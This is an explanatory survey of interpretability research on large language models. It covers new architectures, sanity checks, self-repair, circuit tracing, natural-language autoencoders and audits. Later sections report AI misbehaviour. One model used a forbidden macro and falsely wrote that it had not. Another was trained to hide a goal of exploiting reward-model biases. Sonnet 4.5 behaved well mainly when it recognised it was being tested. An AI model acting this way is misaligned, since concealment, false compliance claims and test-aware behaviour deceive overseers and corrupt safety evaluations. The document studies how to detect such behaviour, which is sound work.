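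In layer 30, the top expert's router weight averaged 0.23, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions. Across the three layers, 85 to 93 per cent of features had one or two main experts, each supplying at least a fifth of the total. One expert mostly handled Java and Android, another the visible parts of websites, and another geography and weather. An auditor interested in one feature could therefore concentrate on a few of the 128 experts. But the method shows only which experts produce a feature, and later layers may use the feature in ways the method can't detect.

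Researchers have less evidence about tracing whole circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a preliminary study of two mixture-of-experts models on 23 short prompts. The study used attribution graphs, which map how the parts of a model influence one another as it produces an answer. Influence was again concentrated in a few experts. In one case, though, the procedure removed every routed expert from layers 25 to 29. Those experts may not have mattered, or the procedure may not suit this kind of model.

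### Layers without an attention pattern

In an ordinary attention layer, researchers can read off how much each token attends to every earlier one, which is how they recognise induction heads. Attribution graphs also rely on this table. They hold attention fixed and trace the remaining connections, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. A state-space layer, such as those in the language model Mamba, has no such table. It updates a memory at each token, and in simplified form one number in that memory follows the rule

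$$h_t = r_t h_{t-1} + w_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $r_t$ is the fraction of the old value that the layer keeps, and $w_t$ sets how strongly it writes the new one. If $r_t$ is always 0.9, an input's contribution falls to 12 per cent after 20 more tokens. Researchers can multiply these fractions together to get something like an attention weight. But the fractions can differ for every number in the memory and change with every token, so there is no single pattern to look at. Patching the memory is also a blunt tool, because the memory combines information from the whole text so far.

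The first tests on such models went fairly well. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three techniques on Mamba and on RWKV, a modern recurrent network: steering vectors, probes for knowledge that a model has learned to misreport, and the tuned lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into a prediction of the next token. Most of the techniques worked, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the recurrent memory. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) used the task about Mary and John and found initial evidence that circuit methods also work on Mamba.

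Other methods had to be adapted. Relevance propagation passes credit for an answer backwards through the network, layer by layer, and *MambaLRP* (2024) developed a version specifically for Mamba. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, rates Mamba's parts as harder to interpret than a transformer's, but warns that such ratings mostly reflect which tools people have built. That seems fair on the evidence so far, but these tests used small models by 2026 standards, and none covered a hybrid like K3, where a circuit could run through both kinds of layer.

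### More than one stream between layers

A less visible change affects the residual stream, the running state to which every layer of an ordinary transformer adds its output. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers can apply the final output matrix to the state halfway through the model to see what it would predict at that point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct effects, which researchers calculated for Chinchilla, also depend on this addition, because a word's final score is a linear function of the summed outputs.

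DeepSeek-V4 has several parallel streams, which it mixes between layers:

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Each row of $X_l$ is one stream. $A_l$ sets how much layer $F_l$ reads from each stream, $C_l$ sets how much it writes to each, and $B_l$ mixes the streams. The model computes all three from the current state, so the connections between layers vary with the input. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't extend naturally to this design.

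The problem looks easier to handle for direct effects than for circuits. DeepSeek's designers require every row and column of $B_l$ to add up to 1, so mixing moves information between streams without changing the total. If a layer writes 2 into the first stream and the mixing step sends a tenth of it to the second, the streams hold 1.8 and 0.2, which add up to 2. So in a model that adds its streams together at the end, researchers could still calculate each layer's direct effect. But to find out how one layer influences another, they have to record all the mixing matrices between the two.

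Researchers have started to adapt their tools to models with several residual streams. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applied the logit lens to each stream separately and then disabled streams one at a time. It found that the stream that mattered varied with the prompt, whereas earlier work on models with 120 and 360 million parameters had found that one stream dominated. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that a typical attention or MLP module effectively used about two of the four streams, and that the dominant stream changed from layer to layer. A tool that reads only one stream could easily miss a feature.

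K3 also breaks this assumption. Its layers selectively retrieve the results of earlier layers, using weights that depend on the input, instead of adding everything to one total.

### Answers that take many steps

Many experiments on language models measure how a change inside the network affects the next token. Diffusion language models such as Steerling-8B fill in several tokens at once over many steps, so there may be no single next token to measure. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted circuit tracing to diffusion image generators by giving its transcoders the model's current step as an input. It traced circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer-based model. The resulting graphs still hold attention fixed, so each one applies to a single prompt.

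Reasoning models predict one token at a time and may write thousands of tokens before they answer. K3 always reasons first. If it writes 10,000 tokens, its answer depends on 10,000 passes through the network, and it chooses each token partly at random. A patch might raise the probability of "wait" at one point from 40 to 60 per cent. In many runs this would change nothing, but in others the model would check its work and reach a different answer. Gradients don't pass through the random choice, so researchers have to repeat the whole process many times. If a model misbehaves in about 8 per cent of runs, 100 runs give a standard error of 2.7 percentage points and 1,000 runs give 0.9. At 10,000 tokens each, 1,000 runs require 10 million tokens for a single patch.

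Recording activations is easier than measuring their causal effects. Researchers can feed a finished transcript back into the model and collect the activations for every token in one pass, then use them to train a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 show that feature extraction can work on a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, but they don't explain how thousands of steps lead to a decision.

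Agents are even harder to interpret, because part of the computation happens outside the network. An agent may run a program, read the result and change its plan, so a complete explanation would have to include the program. Google DeepMind lists agents and long chains of thought among the subjects on which most existing techniques work poorly. Written reasoning does help, since people can read and edit it.

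That advantage shrinks if models do more of their reasoning in activations. Raschka's gallery includes Ouro-Thinking, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. It is a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times before producing output. The extra passes produce no text to read. Researchers can still record the activations, but a feature or probe from the first loop may not mean the same thing in the third.

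### Who can look inside

Most of these methods need the model's weights or activations. Customers who use a closed model over the internet get the text it generates and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. They can change the prompt and run the model many times, but they can't patch an activation or compute a gradient.

In Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. An outside researcher could have noticed that the model sometimes mentioned being tested but could not have run this experiment.

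Outsiders can do interpretability research on open-weight models, which anyone may download, modify and retrain. These models trail the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to estimate the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. Outsiders may therefore have to wait most of a year to study a new behaviour after the leading developers first see it.

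Researchers who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. At 4 bits per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires 18 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi (2026) recommends at least 64 chips for running it efficiently. Researchers can instead use shared infrastructure such as the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau leads at Northeastern University and which hosts open-weight models on its own machines. They send it code that reads or changes activations and get the results back. This spares them from owning the hardware, but it doesn't give them access to closed models, and they can use only the models the project hosts.

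For closed models, the remaining option is an agreement with the developer, which might let outsiders run a probe on the developer's machines or propose an experiment for its staff to carry out. Either could produce evidence about the model that people use. But the developer decides what to allow, and other researchers usually can't repeat the work.

Software designed to serve customers quickly adds further obstacles, as Goodfire found when it recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. When many requests start with the same text, the software computes that part once and reuses the cached result. Kimi reports that this covers more than 90 per cent of input in coding work. A monitor attached to the live system would get no new activations for those tokens, so its operator would have to save the original activations or recompute them. This software also merges several operations into one. DeepSeek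 runs its expert layers this way, so a researcher who wants each expert's separate output, as Zhuo and colleagues did, may need a slower version.

The amount of data grows with the length of the text. If each of K3's 93 layers passes on 7,168 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a session of a million tokens produces about 1.3 terabytes of data. Methods that use gradients need even more memory.

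### General methods or new tools

Researchers can cope with changing designs by preferring methods that assume little about them. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders need only a vector for each token. The Qwen team trained autoencoders for its mixture-of-experts models in much the same way as for its dense ones. Although DeepSeek-V4 has several streams, each layer still receives a single vector of ordinary width, $A_l X_l$, and researchers could train a probe or an autoencoder on that.

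These methods transfer well because they leave out most of how the network computes. A feature in K3 might look like a feature in a dense transformer even if the two models produce it in different ways. Olah wanted a map from parameters to algorithms, which would have to account for the router, the memory and the mixing matrices. General methods therefore work well for monitoring and for finding features, but poorly for full reverse engineering.

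The alternative is to refit the tools for each generation, and so far public tools have lagged behind. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, but Gemma 4 was out by April 2026. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May, covers Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but Qwen3.6 had come out in April. Six of the seven models it covers are base versions, which haven't been trained further to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) filled part of this gap with autoencoders for the instruction-trained versions of three Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

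Refitting tools may get easier where developers copy one another's architectures. Ember-1, which the company Fireworks released in September, has the same architecture as K3, so tools written for one should need little rewriting for the other. AI systems can also do more of the programming. An early version of K3 did most of its developers' work on optimising low-level code, and adapting recording software is a similar task.

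A model's developer can best keep interpretability tools up to date with new architectures, because it knows the design months before anyone else and can build the tools while the model is still in training. Outside researchers can start only after the developer releases the weights, and if the model is closed, they may never learn its design.

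## Whether explanations of large models are correct and useful

An interpretability method can run on the newest model and still explain it incorrectly. Researchers learned this early from image classifiers. They had many methods for making heatmaps, also called saliency maps, from standard networks, and they often judged the maps by how sensible they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some of the best-looking maps had very little to do with what the network had learned.

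### Heatmaps from a network with random weights

To test whether a heatmap explains how a network recognises a bird in a photograph, researchers can replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and make the heatmap again. The randomised network can't recognise birds, so a heatmap that explained how the trained one did it should change. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't have depended on the trained weights.

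Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, by randomising its weights step by step from the output layer down. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back through the network but discards the negative ones, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a neural network. People had trusted these heatmaps because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

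A second version of the test shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights, so a network could only memorise the labels. On handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

Later papers disputed how much this proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of pictures. If a photograph shows one object in the middle, a correct heatmap and a heatmap from a random network may both highlight that object. They therefore put two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso with the trained network but both objects with the random one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients.

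Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when a network's layers are randomised. A method that produced only random noise would get an excellent score, because its heatmaps would change completely. A correct heatmap should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, for example, the upper layers can't use it, and the heatmap should stay blank there. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of each picture to see which ones affected the answer. Guided Backpropagation predicted those parts better than three gradient methods that had scored higher on the randomisation test.

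Neither paper disputes that an explanation of a network must depend on the network. The test can still expose a method that ignores the weights, on tasks where the heatmap ought to change. But passing is weak evidence that a method is correct. Grad-CAM passed, but it can highlight parts of a picture that the network cannot use.

### Readable features in an untrained language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same idea on sparse autoencoders. They randomised the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations. They scored each feature in the usual way, by how well a language model's description of it predicted where it was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those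 from the trained ones. The gap was smaller in the larger models, which counts against using the score on production models.

An untrained model can have readable features because the text it processes is already structured. The word "Paris" enters the model as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find a "Paris" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every token new random numbers at each occurrence, the descriptions did little better than chance. The features of random models also tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score mostly doesn't measure this effect of training.

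Other tests distinguish trained from random models more clearly. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared a trained and a random version of Pythia-1B. The trained version's autoencoders did significantly better on most of the tests with known labels, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. Simple probes on the activations were 94 per cent accurate with the trained model and 84 per cent with the random one. The random model's result shows that a probe can be accurate even if the model never learned to compute the property, because the information is already in the text.

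*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Each of the 3,200 features had a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and about 20 were mixed at a time to imitate a model's activations. As in real text, some features were common and others very rare. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The task itself was solvable, since the fourth kind found 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common.

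Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained a similar share of the variation in one layer, at least 65 per cent. The made-up activations may be a poor imitation of Claude's, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can explain about this much of the variation and still miss most of the features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and were about as good for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing what a model does (0.73 against 0.72). One version let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at or above 0.8. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some learned direction, so it may have picked up something real.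 Even so, because these restrictions hardly lower the scores, the scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

### When other parts compensate

Researchers can test whether an explanation is correct, as well as readable, by removing part of the model and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. In language models the result is harder to interpret than it seems, because other parts often make up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were the first known case.

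In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters can compensate when one of its layers is disrupted. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed much more to the right answer than before. Some networks learn to cope with missing parts because their developers switch parts off at random during training, a technique called dropout, but this model was trained without it.

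Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads, using several families of models and ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the right next token. Removing the head should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3, an effect called self-repair. The amount restored varied a great deal from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later parts of the model restored almost nothing, and sometimes they overcompensated and the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying their results by a fixed number.

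Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides its state by a number proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the right token's score was 10 and the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, the other parts supply 9.5. Scaling them up by 2 per cent raises that to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for as much as 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured.

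Self-repair in GPT-2 small also happens partly because some heads suppress answers that earlier heads have already promoted. Removing the name movers leaves these heads with less to suppress, so the right name's score falls less than expected. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two such heads explain 39 per cent of the self-repair in the task about Mary and John. So the compensation doesn't always come from backup heads that do the same job as the removed ones.

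Negative results are especially weak evidence when other parts of a model can compensate for a disabled one. Suppose an auditor disables a circuit suspected of causing deception and the model behaves as before. The circuit may be harmless, or another part may have taken over its role. The auditor can measure the circuit's direct contribution by freezing all the later parts at their original activations, but this misses any effect the circuit has through those parts.

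### Stand-ins that fail on new inputs

Nobody can follow thousands of numbers at once, so researchers often simplify part of a model, explain the simplified version and assume that the explanation holds for the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption on small transformers.

One of their tasks was to close brackets in the right order, so that after "( [ ] {" the next closing bracket must be "}". The training examples had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. An attention head in the second layer learned to find the most recent bracket that was still open. The researchers compressed this head's queries and keys to as few as four dimensions, and on familiar patterns of brackets the simplified model still gave the same answer as the original nearly every time. On new patterns the original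 model remained almost perfect but the simplified one often gave a different answer, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

A different simplification caused the opposite mistake. The researchers made the head put all its attention on a single token. The simplified model matched the original closely except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. An auditor relying on the simplified model would have expected the original to succeed in some cases where it failed.

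Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. One head that copied repeated names, apparently an induction head, was especially sensitive. After simplification, the model agreed with the original on about 75 per cent of repeated words in Java but as few as 61 per cent in programming languages it had not seen in training.

These models were tiny, but Lieberum and colleagues' compressed version of Chinchilla's letter-choosing heads had a similar weakness, since it worked poorly on random capital letters. The problem is most serious for safety work, because a hidden danger is likely to appear on inputs nobody has tried.

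### Circuit tracing in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, which relies on a much larger stand-in. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's MLPs. Swapping it in for the MLPs gives a replacement model made of features that people can try to label. To explain one answer, the researchers then adapt the replacement model to that one prompt:

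1. They run Claude on the prompt and record where every attention head attends. The replacement model reuses these attention patterns instead of working out its own.
2. They compare each MLP's real output with the transcoder's imitation and add the difference back as an error term.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With attention and a few scaling factors held fixed, this takes only multiplication and addition.
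4. They delete the weak connections, group similar features and read what remains as an attribution graph.

The error term for the MLP in layer $\ell$ is simply what the features leave out:

$$m_\ell = \hat{m}_\ell + e_\ell$$

If the real output is 5 in some direction and the features supply 4, then the error term $e_\ell$ is 1. With the error terms included, the replacement model gives exactly the same answer as Claude on that prompt. The arithmetic guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence that the features are right. In a test on a smaller model, a replacement model without error terms chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Error terms also have no labels, so if much of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph leaves that influence unexplained.

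A graph built with fixed attention patterns can show that a head copied information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token, which often matters more. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for instance, the hard part is deciding which letter to attend to. A graph could trace the letter B from the question to the answer and omit the reason the model chose B.

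Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and the published examples come mostly from that quarter. In one, Claude completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were already active at the end of that line, before Claude had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed those features in Claude itself, it ended the second line with a different word. Such checks make the successful cases convincing because they test the stand-in's prediction on the real model, but they confirm only the main steps in the graph.

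### Descriptions that contain inventions

Reading an attribution graph takes skill and time. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described a tool that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

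$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The descriptions recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the formula does not require them to be true or even readable. The researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by another model. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text.

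The descriptions contain many false claims. One description, for a passage on Korean history, named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. These rules of thumb help, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could test them only on claims about the text, because there is no way to look up whether a model was "thinking about" a grader.

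The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do. Suppose an activation represents only that a chemistry question is written in the style of an exam. The verbaliser could easily add that somebody is testing the model, and this would look like a discovery about the model's internal state.

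The best evidence for the descriptions comes from independent checks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

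They also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. For the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. The description had therefore probably captured something the model was using, but had probably also missed or blurred a good deal.

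In another case, Opus 4.6 was asked to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied mainly on its own result. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An auditor who had only the descriptions could have suspected planned deception.

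Anthropic used the tool again before releasing Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had received a task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, though the model had written nothing about doing so. The false line is suspicious by itself. The descriptions supply a motive, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the faulty translations.

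Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the method becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which passages to examine, and they may choose the wrong ones.

### Audits of a model with a planted goal

Researchers can check an explanation of a model's behavior against a goal they trained into the model themselves. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

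Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth could only prompt the model, and it failed. Google DeepMind considers this kind of game a good proxy task because it directly tests whether researchers can work out what is going on inside a model. But four teams is a small sample, and the successful ones could also search the training data, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors full access than for any one interpretability method.

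Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors, which let them vary the tools. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models. Agents with the written descriptions could do this without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any set-up. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the odd behaviours.

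In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder, but only when it was trained on text that included the invented documents, so they may have used it mainly to search for those documents. The new comparison is also partly confounded. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned the documents' contents, although its own training text excluded them. The researchers also applied both tools at a layer where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.

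When agents could search the pretraining data alone, ordinary text search often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents discovered. They did help agents identify the reason behind the behaviours, which is probably what an auditor of a real model would most want to know. Still, a goal that arose by itself in training might not come with documents that state it explicitly.

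### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that probes limited to a few readable sparse autoencoder features mostly did not hold up better than ordinary probes on new kinds of input. The team had good reason to expect an improvement. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones that happen to separate the training examples, while a probe limited to a few readable features should have to rely on the real concept. One possible reason for the result is that an autoencoder discards part of every activation, which can contain information the probe needs. Results were similarly poor for "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

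Simple probes are also used in a commercial product. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work on probes for detecting misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks, had informed the ones deployed in Gemini. Existing probes often failed when the input was much longer than their training examples, so the researchers had to redesign them. They got the best results for the money by combining probes with a language model that judges the text itself. Such a probe can be useful without explaining how Gemini would carry out the attack, as long as it is right often enough on real traffic, which its developers can measure.

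### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The test that Nanda's team cites most prominently is a steering experiment by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Subtracting a direction for recognising tests raised Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. The original 0 per cent could have meant that the model had become safer, or that it behaved well only when it recognised a test. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, did not beat the simple steering vector.

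The 8 per cent is strong evidence against taking the 0 per cent at face value, but it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The true rate on such tasks could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or lower, because altering a model's activations may itself cause bad behaviour. Nanda's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

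Anthropic later used the written descriptions to look for signs of the same problem in Opus 4.6. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 tokens at random and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing.

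Each transcript yields 50 descriptions, so if one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts by mistake ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$). The results on tests therefore need to be compared with ordinary use. The researchers flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic also lowered the rate of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried.

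As a further check, the researchers added a vector representing being tested and found that the descriptions mentioned tests more often. This is weaker evidence, because it may show only that the verbaliser can read a vector that was just added. The method also missed cases. On a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's written remarks did. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, not as an estimate of how often the model suspects a test.

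### Whether success at a task is enough

Nanda's team concluded that "Partial understanding sufficed" in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Lindsey's group exposed a misleading safety score despite knowing very little about how the model recognises tests. Nanda's team would judge even complete reverse engineering by what it achieves on tasks, not by how closely it reproduces a model's activations.

The opposing view is that success on a task supports a narrower claim than people tend to draw from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. If a probe predicts when a model will refuse a request, the activations contain information about refusal. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, they affect refusal on the prompts that the researchers tried. Neither result shows that these activations are *the* mechanism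 of refusal, or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak. By the same reasoning, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports a claim about those tests on that model, but does not show whether the same technique will work on a successor.

The right standard seems to depend on the task. The operator of a misuse probe can measure its errors on real traffic and retrain it when they rise, so an explanation is useful but not essential. An auditor who wants to certify that a model has no hidden goal has a much harder task, because nobody can build a test set for dangers nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

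In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that uses a points system to decide which patients with chest pain to fast-track. A patient with 1.5 points needs 2 to qualify. When an abnormal blood test adds 1 point, the nurse can see exactly why the decision changed. A chatbot can give a fluent reason for the same decision, but the nurse has no fixed rule to check it against. They also cite studies in which saliency maps persuaded people without helping them, and sometimes made them rely more on wrong answers. A picture of a model's circuits could have the same effect on a doctor.

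Requiring explanations to be tested on tasks is still a good defence against those that merely look right. Researchers could have studied readable features for years without learning that a random model has them too. But tasks can mislead in the same way. Probes were 84 per cent accurate on an untrained model, and partly random autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones at probing and editing. Task scores therefore need to be compared with a random baseline, just as heatmaps do.

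Both camps should be impressed when an explanation predicts something that nobody knew and that can be checked by other means. For example, in the case of the Russian answers from Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to predict a particular kind of error in the training data, then found it. They didn't need a full account of the model to make the prediction, or to trust the descriptions to confirm it.
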